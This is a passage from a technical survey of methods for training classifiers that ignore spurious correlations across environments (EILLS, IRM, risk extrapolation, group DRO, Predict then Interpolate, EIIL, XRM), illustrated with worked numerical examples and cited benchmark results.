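Here Eₑ is the average in environment e, and 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} is 1 if the model uses feature j and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty, and the developer sets its strength with γ. For each feature in use, the penalty measures how strongly the feature correlates with the model's error in each environment. Any remaining correlation means that different weights would reduce the squared error there. The penalty is therefore zero only if the weights are the best ones for the chosen features in every environment. A model with no features also has zero penalty, but its squared error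 is high.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with two features:

- x₁ is normally distributed with variance 0.5.
- The label y is x₁ plus independent noise with variance 0.5.
- x₂ is sy plus independent noise with variance 1.

The strength of the spurious relation, s, is s₁ in one environment and s₂ in the other. The right weights are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The table shows the weights from least-squares regression with equal amounts of data from both environments.

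| s₁ and s₂ | Pooled weights on x₁ and x₂ | Weight on x₂ alone, in each environment | Weight on x₂ beside x₁, in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.33 and −0.33 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.91 and 0.18 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.33 and 0 |
| 2 and ½ | 0.67 and 0.27 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.33 and 0.22 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

In the first row, s₁ + s₂ = 0, and x₂ behaves like S. The two biases cancel, so the pooled regression is already correct. The weights of x₂ within the environments still show that it is spurious, because they have opposite signs. The penalty also rises from 0 to 0.5γ if x₂ gets even a tiny weight while x₁ keeps its weight of 1. The correct weights minimise both parts of the objective, so any positive γ works.

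When the biases don't cancel, γ must be large enough to outweigh the accuracy gained by using x₂. Fan and colleagues show that, as long as s₁s₂ is not close to 1, the required γ grows roughly with the square of |s₁ + s₂|/|s₁ − s₂|, the strength of the spurious relation relative to its change. They apply the same idea to cows on grass and camels on sand. If the shares of these pairings in two datasets are 90% and 60%, or 51% and 53%, a moderate γ is enough, but shares of 90% and 89% need a much larger γ and more data. As a rough guide, measuring each share from 50% gives ratios of 1.7, 2 and 79 for the three pairs.

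The method also needs an *identification condition*. If a set includes a feature whose correlation with the noise in y doesn't average out to zero across environments, the best weights for that set must differ between at least two environments. The last two rows of the table violate this condition. If s₁ = s₂, the environments are identical. If s₁s₂ = 1, as with 2 and ½, the best weight on x₂ alone is 0.40 in both environments, so {x₂} looks as stable as {x₁}. The average squared error is also 0.5 for both sets, so the first part of the objective can't distinguish them either.

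The sets {x₁} and {x₂} can be told apart by the variance of their errors. With x₂ alone, the variance is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while with x₁ alone it is 0.5 in both. Peters and colleagues' tests compare variances as well as weights, so they would reject {x₂}. Strengths that produce this exact coincidence are unlikely in practice, but strengths close to them would make the two sets hard to tell apart by their weights.

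Two environments can be enough for EILLS, but finding the exact minimum again takes a search over subsets. Fan and colleagues tried a smooth approximation with 70 features, which allows gradient descent but isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. EILLS can also perform poorly with small samples. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) reports a simulation with two core features, eight spurious ones and four irrelevant ones, using 50 examples from each of six environments. EILLS found exactly the right set in 7% of runs. The paper's own method found it in 95%, on data that largely fit its assumptions. That method models each feature as either helping to predict the label, with one weight shared by all environments, or depending on the label, with a separate strength in each environment.

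Dropping every unstable feature can also reduce accuracy. Gu and colleagues imagine that 95% of cows stand on grass in one dataset and 70% in another, with the same shares for camels on sand. A model that ignores the background is safest if the pattern might reverse, but it loses useful information wherever the share stays above 50%. They propose a softer penalty on each feature's weight, which is larger when the feature could make predictions vary more between environments. A developer can adjust the penalty's strength to move gradually from the pooled regression towards the invariant one.

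### What more data cannot reveal

Suppose S agreed with the label 90% of the time in both A and B. It would pass every test in this section, and it would predict the label better than C. More examples from A and B would only make the 90% estimate more precise. Comparing the observed environments cannot reveal a spurious feature that behaves the same way in all of them.

Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this limit for models that build their own features from the inputs. Their data has d inputs, and weighted sums of these inputs give k core dimensions and d − k spurious ones. The label is a weighted sum of the core dimensions plus noise. Each spurious dimension is the label multiplied by a strength, plus noise. Only these strengths, written together as μₑ, change between environments. If μₑ is the same in every environment, no sample size is large enough to identify the core dimensions.

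Varying the strength of every spurious input across environments is not always enough either, because a combination of inputs can keep the same strength. Suppose input a has a strength of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while input b has a strength of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Their sum a + b has a strength of 1 in both, so a network that adds them gets a spurious feature that looks stable. A third environment where both inputs have a strength of 1 would expose the sum, because its strength there is 2.

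Zhou and colleagues' *diversity condition* generalises this example. It requires the differences between the environments' lists of strengths to together cover all d − k spurious dimensions. When it holds, the core part is identifiable, apart from rare coincidences. Each environment after the first adds at most one independent difference, so the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 with 20 inputs and four core dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fan and colleagues need only two environments in their example because they choose among named features rather than all possible sums.

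The amount of change matters as well as its variety. When the changes cover all the spurious dimensions about equally, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and γ is now the size of the largest difference between them in a spurious feature. Halving that difference quadruples the number of examples.

Zhou and colleagues also construct datasets from which an exhaustive search can recover a single core dimension with a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can. This result assumes that a certain problem of finding a few relevant inputs among many is hard on average. In simulations with 20 features, four of them core, and four environments, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

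Fast methods work in some cases. For example, a developer can test features one at a time in a linear model where core and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment. This relies on the linear relation. In the review grammar, the link and the adjective are also uncorrelated within each collection, but only the pair has a stable relation to the sentiment.

The simulations support the emphasis on diversity. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% (chance level) to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data raised the share from 70% to 100%.

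The evidence from images is harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, moving from no diversity to high diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for invariant risk minimisation, but also from 54% to 76% for ordinary training, so most of the gain did not depend on a method that compares environments. For photographs of faces and birds, the "low diversity" setting had a strong spurious correlation common to all environments and the "high diversity" setting had none. Ordinary training improved from 76% to 89% on faces and from 68% to 84% on birds, but it should improve when the correlation disappears, so these results don't isolate the effect of diversity.

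Extra assumptions can sometimes get around the limit. In Zhang and colleagues' simplest model, the core features are independent of each other, while the spurious ones correlate because they all depend on the label. Their method could use this pattern to find the right set even when the environments were identical, provided there were two or three core features rather than one.

### Choosing environments

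The most useful new environment is usually one where the suspect features behave very differently. Zhang and colleagues started with one simulated environment, added a second with the same distribution, and then added a third in which every spurious feature reversed direction. Using all three environments with 25 examples each gave better results than using the first two with 50 each, despite the smaller total. For a chest X-ray classifier, data from a hospital with different equipment and procedures is therefore likely to help more than another year of data from the same hospital.

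Developers can use Zhou and colleagues' median range of correlations to check how diverse their existing environments are. If the median is small, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting more varied environments before collecting more examples. But the median can mislead. If only a tenth of the features are unstable, it will be close to zero no matter how much those features change, so it is worth looking at the largest ranges too.

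The environments should also vary the suspect features separately, because otherwise a model may find a combination of them that looks stable. For invariant causal prediction, they should also vary how common the core features are, because otherwise the method may return no features. Peters and colleagues show that, in some linear systems, changing a single direct cause of the label is enough to identify all the direct causes. Changing a consequence of the label only rules that consequence out, and changing something unrelated to all the other variables doesn't help.

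Environments must not depend on the label or its consequences. Suppose patients with C = 1 have a 75% chance of pneumonia, and a developer divides patients by whether they later received antibiotics. If 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones received them, the chance of pneumonia when C = 1 is 96% in the treated group and 25% in the untreated one, so the core feature looks unstable. Dividing the data by something the label cannot influence, such as the year of admission, avoids this problem and preserves the procedure's guarantee.

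The label must mean the same thing in every environment. If one hospital uses a broader definition of pneumonia, even the core features will have a different relation to the label there, and the tests may reject every set of features. To tolerate a few such environments, Peters and colleagues suggest that the developer decide how many might be affected and keep a set if its relation to the label is stable in all but that many.

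Merging small environments makes each test more sensitive, but it can remove the differences between environments that the tests rely on. For example, pairing each hospital that resembles A with one that resembles B would hide S again. Peters and colleagues allow developers to try several ways of merging if they use a stricter threshold to account for the extra tests.

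## Training a classifier to ignore inconsistent features

Testing features requires listing them and recording their values for every example. A neural network that takes pixels or words as input learns its own features during training, so nobody can list them in advance. Researchers have therefore changed the training objective so that using a feature doesn't improve the network's score if the feature's relation to the label varies between environments. The methods in this section need to know which environment each example came from, but they don't need a list of features.

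In the running example, ERM already follows the core feature C when A and B supply equal numbers of examples and the input contains no environment cue, so these methods aren't needed. They help when the mix is uneven. Suppose the data come from ten hospitals of equal size, nine that behave like A and one that behaves like B. ERM then follows S, as it did earlier when A supplied 90% of the data, and is wrong 90% of the time at the tenth hospital. Giving each hospital equal weight would restore the balance if A were one large hospital, but here it changes nothing because the ten hospitals are already the same size.

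### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) in 2019. It divides the model into a *representation* Φ, which turns an input into learned features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total error, on the condition that the same w is the best classifier in every environment:

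minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w is also the best classifier on Φ in each environment e

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. A representation that contains only C meets the condition, but one that contains only S does not, because the best classifier follows S in environment A and predicts the opposite in environment B.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1:

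Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if someone scaled all the outputs up or down together. If it is zero in every environment, no rescaling would reduce the error in any of them. The developer sets λ, the strength of the penalty.

The running example can be worked through with squared error, coding each feature and the label as −1 or 1. For a model that outputs aS, the derivative is 2a(a − rₑ), where rₑ is the correlation between S and the label, +0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Only a = 0 removes the penalty in both. At a = 0.8, the best weight for A, the squared derivative is 0 in A and 6.55 in B. C has a correlation of 0.5 in both environments, so 0.5C has no penalty in either. Among weighted sums of C and S, only 0.5C and the constant zero have no penalty in both. A large λ therefore favours C even with nine hospitals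 like A and one like B, a mix for which ERM would give weights of 0.33 to C and 0.53 to S.

The constant zero is a problem in practice because it satisfies the penalty perfectly but predicts nothing. If C is the only input, the objective has a second local minimum at a weight near zero once λ exceeds 8, and at λ = 100 that weight is about 0.005. Gradient descent that starts nearby will stay there. Something similar seems to have happened when Huh and Baidya used one of their two optimisation methods. On all three of their classification tasks, IRMv1 finished with an average loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, which is the loss of a model that always gives both labels a probability of one half.

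The penalty can also be zero for a predictor that is not invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether such predictors could satisfy both parts of their objective, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines this question. A small calculation shows that they can. Suppose the core feature matches the label 90% of the time instead of 75%. The predictor 0.625C + 0.331S then has zero penalty in every environment, however S behaves there. When C and S are both 1, it outputs 0.96, but the true average label is 0.98 where S matches the label 90% of the time and 0 where S matches it 10% of the time. The penalty is still zero because it depends only on whether scaling all the outputs by the same factor would reduce the error, so outputs that are too high can offset outputs that are too low.

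If S matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, this predictor has an average squared error of 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor based on C, so IRMv1 selects it. In a new environment where S matches the label 10% of the time, the predictor's error is 0.76. The running example doesn't have this problem, because no such predictor exists when C matches the label less than about 85% of the time.

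### Comparing the errors themselves

*Risk extrapolation* is simpler. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, credit it to Krueger and colleagues. One version adds the variance of the environments' errors to the ordinary objective:

average error + β × variance of the errors across environments

A model that follows S has an error of 10% in A and 90% in B, so the variance of its error is 0.16. A model that follows C has an error of 25% in both, so the variance is zero. With the ten hospitals, the variance for S falls to 0.058, because nine of the ten errors are equal. Training then produces a model that follows C if β is above about 1.2.

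The method takes its name from another version, which minimises the worst error over weighted mixtures of the environments. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative, which lets a developer train against conditions more extreme than any in the data. For example, with a weight of 1.1 on B and −0.1 on A, the error of S is 98%, as it would be at a hospital where S matched the label only 2% of the time. The error of C stays at 25%.

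*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the error in whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models f: the largest R_g(f) over all groups g

With A and B as the groups, the worst error is 90% for S and 25% for C, so group DRO picks C. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual algorithm, which at each step computes the loss of every group, raises the weights of groups that have had high losses, and updates the model on the weighted total. Large networks can memorise the few examples in a small group, which lowers that group's training loss without the network learning anything useful. The standard version therefore stops training early and needs strong regularisation, which discourages large network weights.

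Group DRO relies on the feature's correlation with the label reversing between environments. In the training data of Colored MNIST, the worst error is 20% for colour and 25% for the digit's shape, so group DRO trains the classifier to use colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, with non-negative weights. Colour's error rates are 10% and 20%, so any such average is at most 20%, which is below the 25% for shape.

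Risk extrapolation can reject colour, but only with a strong penalty. The variance of colour's error rate across the training environments is only 0.0025, so β must exceed 40 before the objective favours shape over colour. The version with negative weights needs weights of 8 and −7 to reproduce the 90% error that colour has in the Colored MNIST test environment.

### Predict then Interpolate

Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, keep group DRO but build better groups for it:

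1. Train a separate classifier in each environment.
2. Run each classifier on every other environment, and divide the examples there into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train the final model with group DRO, using these sets as the groups.

In the running example, the classifier trained in A follows S. It divides B as follows:

| Examples in B | Number | S matches the label | C matches the label |
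|---|---|---|---|
| A's classifier is right | 100 | 100% | 75% |
| A's classifier is wrong | 900 | 0% | 75% |

In an equal mixture of the two sets, S matches the label half the time, so it is useless for prediction, while C still matches it 75% of the time. B's classifier predicts the opposite of S and splits A in the same way. Across the four sets, a model that follows S has a worst-case error of 100%, compared with 25% for a model that follows C.

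This also works when the feature correlates with the label in the same direction in every environment. If S matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, a classifier that follows S makes its mistakes where S fails. Bao and colleagues prove that the correlation becomes negative among the mistakes when the classifier was trained on the environment with the stronger positive correlation. They assume that the labels are balanced, that the sound and unstable features are independent given the label, and that the unstable feature is equally common in both environments. In an experiment on beer reviews with an artificial word added, the word's correlation with the label was 0.80 and 0.60 in the two environments, and −0.80 among the mistakes.

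Training minimises the final model's worst error over all mixtures of the sets, rather than its error on the particular mixture that makes S useless. Bao and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee the model will ignore S.

### A rule that passes as invariant

All of this assumes that the model cannot tell A from B. With an environment cue, it can follow S in A and reverse it in B. Earlier calculations showed that ERM chooses this rule, and that it fails in a new environment. The methods meant to replace ERM mostly choose it too:

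| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Variance of errors | Largest IRMv1 penalty | Worst error in Predict then Interpolate's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow C | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Follow S | 10% | 90% | 0.16 | 6.55 | 100% |
| Follow S in A, reverse it in B | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

IRM accepts the cue rule for the same reason that Wald and colleagues' calibration test did. The rule's prediction, T, relates to the label in the same way in both environments, so the same classifier on T is best in both. This makes T invariant under IRM's definition, and T has a lower error than C. For risk extrapolation, the errors in the two environments are equal, and for group DRO, the worst error is 10%. Increasing λ or β has no effect because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

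Bao and colleagues raise a more extreme form of the same objection to IRM. A representation that simply encodes the label is perfectly invariant, even if the model used unstable features to compute it.

The paper's own method rejects the cue rule in this example because each classifier in step 1 is trained on only one environment, where the cue never changes, so it cannot learn to use the cue. In B, the cue rule reverses S, so it is wrong on all 100 examples where S matches the label. The method would fail if S matched the label in all of A and none of B. A's classifier would then be wrong on every example in B, leaving nothing to divide, so the groups would be A and B themselves and the method would accept the cue rule. A's classifier might also behave unpredictably on images from a scanner that was not in its training data.

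Identifying S as the spurious feature doesn't necessarily help group DRO either. Developers often form one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, which gives four groups of 500 in the pooled data. The cue rule is wrong on only 50 examples in each group, so its worst-group error is still 10%. Its failure shows up only if the developer also divides the groups by environment, because the rule is wrong on all 50 examples in A with label 1 and S = 0.

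### Exposing the rule

A third environment can expose the cue rule if it looks like one of the first two but has a different relation between S and the label. Suppose hospital D uses the same scanner as A, but S is random there. The cue rule is wrong 10% of the time in A and B and 50% of the time in D. Its average error of 23% is still below the 25% error of C, so accuracy on the pooled data does not reveal the problem. But its worst error is 50%, and its predictions of 0.9 are correct only half the time in D. Group DRO, IRM with a strong penalty, and risk extrapolation with β above about 0.5 all reject it.

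The model can still use a narrower rule that follows C on images that look like hospital A's and reverses S on images that look like hospital B's. This rule's error is 25% in A, 10% in B and 25% in D. Group DRO ranks it equal to C, since both have a worst error of 25%. IRM ranks it above C, because its probabilities are correct in all three hospitals and its error is lower. Ruling out the narrower rule requires a fourth hospital with B's scanner and a different relation between S and the label.

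A hospital with its own recognisable scanner would expose nothing, because the model could follow C there and keep its old rules for A and B. Adding environments therefore helps only if each recognisable kind of input then occurs with more than one relation between S and the label.

The alternative is to hide the cue, for example by cropping out hospital markings or standardising the colours of tissue slides. A developer can check the result by training a classifier to predict the environment from the input. In the running example, the classifier should reach 70% accuracy even when the cue is gone, because C and S have the same value in 70% of A's examples and only 30% of B's. This remaining information is harmless because a model that guesses "A" when C and S are equal, then follows S for A and reverses it for B, always follows C. Accuracy well above 70% would suggest that a real cue remains.

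The developer has to remove the cue before the network can combine it with S. Some methods instead train a representation to have the same distribution in every environment. This requirement does not exclude T, which is 1 for half of the examples in both A and B and has the same distribution in both even within each class. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that these methods can also reject a core feature just because it is more common in one environment than in another.

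### The number of environments

Even without a cue, a combination of unstable features can look stable, as the sum of two inputs did in the previous section. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label y is −1 or 1. Each core feature is normally distributed around a multiple of y that is the same in every environment, while for each *environmental* feature the multiple depends on the environment.

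Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. Both have average y in environment A, but in environment B their averages are −y and 3y. The first feature reverses direction, much like S. But the sum of the two has an average of 2y and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both, and it is right 92% of the time. If a classifier on the core feature is right 75% of the time, IRM uses the sum instead. In a new environment where both averages are −y, the classifier on the sum is right 8% of the time.

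Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state the general form as a lemma. Let μₑ be the list of the environmental features' averages for y = 1 in environment e, and σₑ² their variance. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and no environment's list is a weighted sum of the others, then there is a direction p and a positive number β for which

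p·μₑ/σₑ² = β in every environment

The best weight on the combination p·z of the environmental features z is then 2β everywhere. Ming and colleagues call p a "short-cut".

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM's best linear solution uses environmental features whenever there are at least as many of them as environments. With more environments than environmental features, and barring rare coincidences, any useful linear solution that meets IRM's condition ignores them. With 100 environmental features, IRM therefore needs at least 101 environments, the same count as in Zhou and colleagues' diversity condition, and few projects have that many. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to related objectives, including those that penalise the variance of the errors.

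For networks that can learn any function, the proof constructs a predictor that uses only core features on inputs resembling the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With many environmental features, almost all of the training data fall in the first region, so the penalty is close to zero. Almost all of the data from a sufficiently different environment fall in the second region, where the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time if the environmental features reverse strongly enough. That figure assumes training environments in which the features point in roughly the same direction, so it doesn't cover features like S that cancel out. The proof also shows only that such a predictor exists and scores well, not that training would find it.

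A model that relies on a shortcut can also be confident about inputs that belong to no class. Ming and colleagues prove that, for any level of confidence, there is an input with no core feature on which such a model is that confident. They also gave landscapes without birds to models trained by ERM to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The models classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the land scenes as landbirds.

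### Early results

The first experiments were promising. Arjovsky and colleagues trained each type of model ten times on Colored MNIST. ERM was 87% accurate in the training environments but only 17% accurate in the test environment, while IRM was 71% accurate in training and 67% in the test. A model trained on grey images reached 73% in the test, close to the 75% maximum possible using shape alone.

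Bao and colleagues used a harder version with ten digit classes, and three sets of beer reviews in which the spurious feature was an artificial word. The colour or word matched the label about 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test data. The table gives test accuracy when the researchers chose each method's settings using data from the training environments. The last column is for group DRO with groups based on the spurious feature.

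| Task | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Predict then Interpolate | Group DRO, feature known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14% | 21% | 13% | 70% | 72% |
| Reviews, look | 61% | 63% | 63% | 71% | 74% |
| Reviews, aroma | 52% | 53% | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Reviews, taste | 47% | 46% | 44% | 62% | 66% |

Predict then Interpolate beat IRM by 24 points on average. The gain was 57 points on the digits and between 7 and 17 on the reviews, so the average doesn't represent the gain on a typical task well.

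IRM was much more accurate when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, reaching 45% on the digits and 60–66% on the reviews. Accuracy in the training environments is a poor basis for choosing the strength of the penalty, because using the spurious feature raises that accuracy. A developer without data from a changed environment may therefore choose a penalty that is too weak.

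Bao and colleagues also tried environments that they had not constructed. One task was to predict hair colour from photographs of faces, with women and men as the environments. The other was to find abstracts about cancer risk in people with gene mutations, with the environments divided by whether the abstract concerned breast cancer. They then examined many other attributes, such as wearing a hat, and averaged the worst-group accuracies:

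| Task | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Predict then Interpolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 60% | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Cancer abstracts | 55% | 58% | 67% | 74% |

Some of the groups must be very small, since several of the reported accuracies are exactly 16.67%, 33.33% or 50%, so the margins of 3 and 7 points over group DRO are uncertain. Label frequencies also explain part of how the method worked on hair colour. Only 2% of the men were blond, so the classifier trained on men called every woman dark-haired, and its mistakes were the blond women.

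### Later comparisons with ordinary training

These results are early, and broader comparisons have been less favourable. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) reports no clear evidence that methods of this kind outperform ERM across standard benchmarks. It considers *label noise*, meaning labels that the core features fail to predict, as a possible explanation. Colored MNIST has a lot of label noise, because a quarter of its labels disagree with the digit's shape.

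Their argument counts the examples that a large network has to memorise. Suppose a spurious feature matches the true label in 900 of 1,000 training examples. Without noise, a network that relies on it must memorise the other 100, while a network that relies on the core features needs to memorise none. Now flip a quarter of the labels at random. The core network must memorise 250 examples and the spurious one 300, so the core network's advantage has halved. In general, the advantage is

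n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the share in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels. Memorising examples increases the weights, which training tends to keep small. If the spurious feature is also easier to learn, noise can tip the balance in its favour.

Qiao and Low show that IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO resist label noise better than ERM, and that this helps on artificial data. But it didn't reliably improve accuracy on real datasets to which they added noise. They suggest that ERM's reliance on spurious features may be less severe in practice than in the artificial tests. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well when the core features completely determine the label, as they nearly do when people label clear photographs. Average accuracy may also hide some of the benefit, since a method that helped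 only on subsets like those Salaudeen and colleagues found could look no better than ERM overall.

Yoshida and Slavakis identify another reason for IRM's weak results. They prove that the IRMv1 penalty cannot exceed a multiple of the training error, so a network that fits every training environment closely has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. Large networks can often fit this closely, especially when the environments are similar. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square the derivative for each example before averaging, then apply risk extrapolation to the result. They report better accuracy than earlier versions of IRM on artificial data and four image datasets. However, the new penalty is no longer zero for the right predictor when labels are noisy. In the running example, it is 0.75 in both environments for 0.5C but still 0 for the constant zero.

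Delzer and Bender tested group DRO under harsh conditions, but did not test IRM, risk extrapolation or Predict then Interpolate. They trained image classifiers on nine datasets, each with a known spurious feature. Eight of the datasets had 800 training images, including only eight from the smallest group, and 200 validation images, including two from that group. They then applied each correction method to the same biased classifiers. Group DRO with correct group labels raised the average worst-group accuracy across the nine datasets from 22% to 48%, but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7% to 5% on one dataset of smiling faces.

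The most consistent method was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which reached an average of 63%. It alters each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If only the spurious feature has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not use. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage. Developers normally use it from the start of training, but here it started with classifiers that already fitted most of their training data almost perfectly, which left little error to correct.

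The smallest group had only two validation images, so the choice of a method's settings also depended partly on chance. Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy consistently overestimated test accuracy and, on some datasets, led to the wrong settings. The same shortage would affect Predict then Interpolate in the running example, where S matches the label in only 100 of B's 1,000 examples. If B had 80 examples instead, S would match the label in only eight.

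## Finding the groups when none are labelled

Many datasets have no record of which environment each example came from, sometimes for privacy reasons and sometimes because nobody thought to keep one.

Without the record, a spurious feature that has zero correlation with the label can be undetectable. In the running example, S matches the label half of the time whether or not C does, so no statistic computed from C, S and the label can distinguish S from a coin toss, however large the dataset. If the input also contains an environment cue, a statistic that includes the cue can do so, because S and the cue together predict the label.

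Most methods for recovering groups start by training an ordinary model, the *reference model*. They assume that it relies on the spurious feature, so its mistakes should be the examples where that feature points to the wrong label. If the reference model recognises cows by grass, its mistakes will include the cows on beaches. Predict then Interpolate also divides data by mistakes, but it trains its classifiers on labelled environments.

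### Two ways to split the data

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) developed this idea in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL):

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually by ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust the probabilities to make the model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

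For a reference model that uses a single two-valued feature, Creager and colleagues prove that the worst split puts the examples where the feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the running example, with squared error, values of −1 and 1, and a model that outputs 0.5C, each correct example contributes −0.5 to the derivative and each mistake contributes +1.5. Over 1,500 correct examples and 500 mistakes, these contributions cancel. The worst split maximizes the penalty by putting all the negative contributions in one environment and all the positive ones in the other.

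A large network can memorise the exceptions to its rule, which leaves few mistakes to split by. Developers therefore often stop training the reference model early, and they usually need validation data with group labels to decide when. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. Their method, *cross-risk minimisation*, uses twin networks:

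1. Divide the training data into two random halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the half it does not train on. When a prediction differs from an example's current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with the network's confidence p. For two classes this probability is 2p − 1.
3. Repeat with different training settings and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most replaced labels.
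4. Put an example in the "mistake" group if either network gets its original label wrong.
5. Train the final model with a method such as group DRO, using one group for each combination of label and inferred environment.

Replacing labels makes the twins rely more and more on whatever they learned first. Pezeshki and colleagues hope that this is the spurious feature.

### The running example without group labels

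None of these experiments uses a feature whose correlations cancel out, but we can work out what the two methods would do in the running example from their definitions.

Without an environment cue, ERM relies on C, so EIIL separates the 1,500 examples where C matches the label from the 500 where it doesn't. XRM finds the same split. The twins start with 75% confidence, so they replace about half of the 500 labels that disagree with C. C then matches 87.5% of the current labels, which raises the twins' confidence. If the twins fit the new labels fully each time, only about four of the 500 still disagree with C after three rounds.

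With a perfect cue, a fully trained reference model makes the same decisions as the cue rule, which predicts the label that S indicates in A and the opposite label in B. The model makes 100 mistakes in each environment.

| Inferred group | Examples | C matches the label | S matches | Cue rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, reference model right | 1,500 | 100% | 50% | – |
| No cue, reference model wrong | 500 | 0% | 50% | – |
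| Cue, reference model right | 1,800 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Cue, reference model wrong | 200 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Without a cue, the inferred groups make the core feature C look completely unstable, while S looks the same in both groups. A model that follows C has a worst-group error of 100%. Since S doesn't predict the label either, group DRO can do no better than guess, with an error of 50%, even though the developer's original model was sound and was right 75% of the time.

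With the cue, the split leads group DRO to select C, which has an error of 25% in both groups, over the cue rule, which has a worst error of 100%. With the true group labels A and B, by contrast, group DRO, IRM and risk extrapolation all accepted the cue rule. The split exposes the combination of S and the cue but not S alone, which still matches the label 50% of the time in both inferred groups. A developer who tested only S across these groups would again find nothing.

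The good result also depends on the reference model learning the cue rule, an exclusive-or of S and the cue that is probably harder to learn than C. If a developer stops training early, the reference model may still be following C. The split then removes C, but the cue rule matches the label 90% of the time in both groups, so group DRO selects the cue rule. XRM's third step makes this outcome more likely because it favors twins with more replaced labels. Twins that follow C end with about 500, compared with about 200 for twins that follow the cue rule.

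A weak cue causes the same failure even with full training. If the cue identifies the environment correctly 75% of the time, the cue rule is right 70% of the time, and the reference model uses C instead. Within each inferred group, the cue rule still matches the label 70% of the time, so the final model uses it and fails wherever S is random.

*Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* notes that it is unclear how to find a reference model that focuses on the spurious feature. It proposes retraining the reference model on the larger inferred group and splitting again. But when the reference model follows C, C matches every label in that group, so retraining makes the model rely even more on C instead of the spurious feature.

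### When the core feature is the better predictor

Experiments by Creager and colleagues show the same failure with features that do correlate with the label. They varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. With the standard 25% of labels flipped, shape is a weaker predictor than colour. EIIL then reached 68% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 66% for IRM with the true environments and 14% for ERM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape is the better predictor, and ERM did well while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they gave it a reference model built to use only colour.

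In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) made a version of the dataset in which colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time. Shape is spurious and matches the label 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM classified 80% of test images correctly and IRM with the true environments 85%, but EIIL only 18%.

They also simulated data whose spurious feature changed between two time periods. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments. The first two columns show how often the sign of each feature's underlying mean matches the label. For the spurious feature, this rate is averaged over the two periods.

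| Core feature | Spurious feature | ERM | EIIL | IRM, true periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57% | 17% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 42% | 47% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 23% | 54% | 76% |
| 80% | 85% | 26% | 49% | 76% |

EIIL does better than ERM except when the core feature is clearly a better predictor than the spurious one, and then it does much worse. A feature like S, with an average rate of 50%, is an extreme case of that exception.

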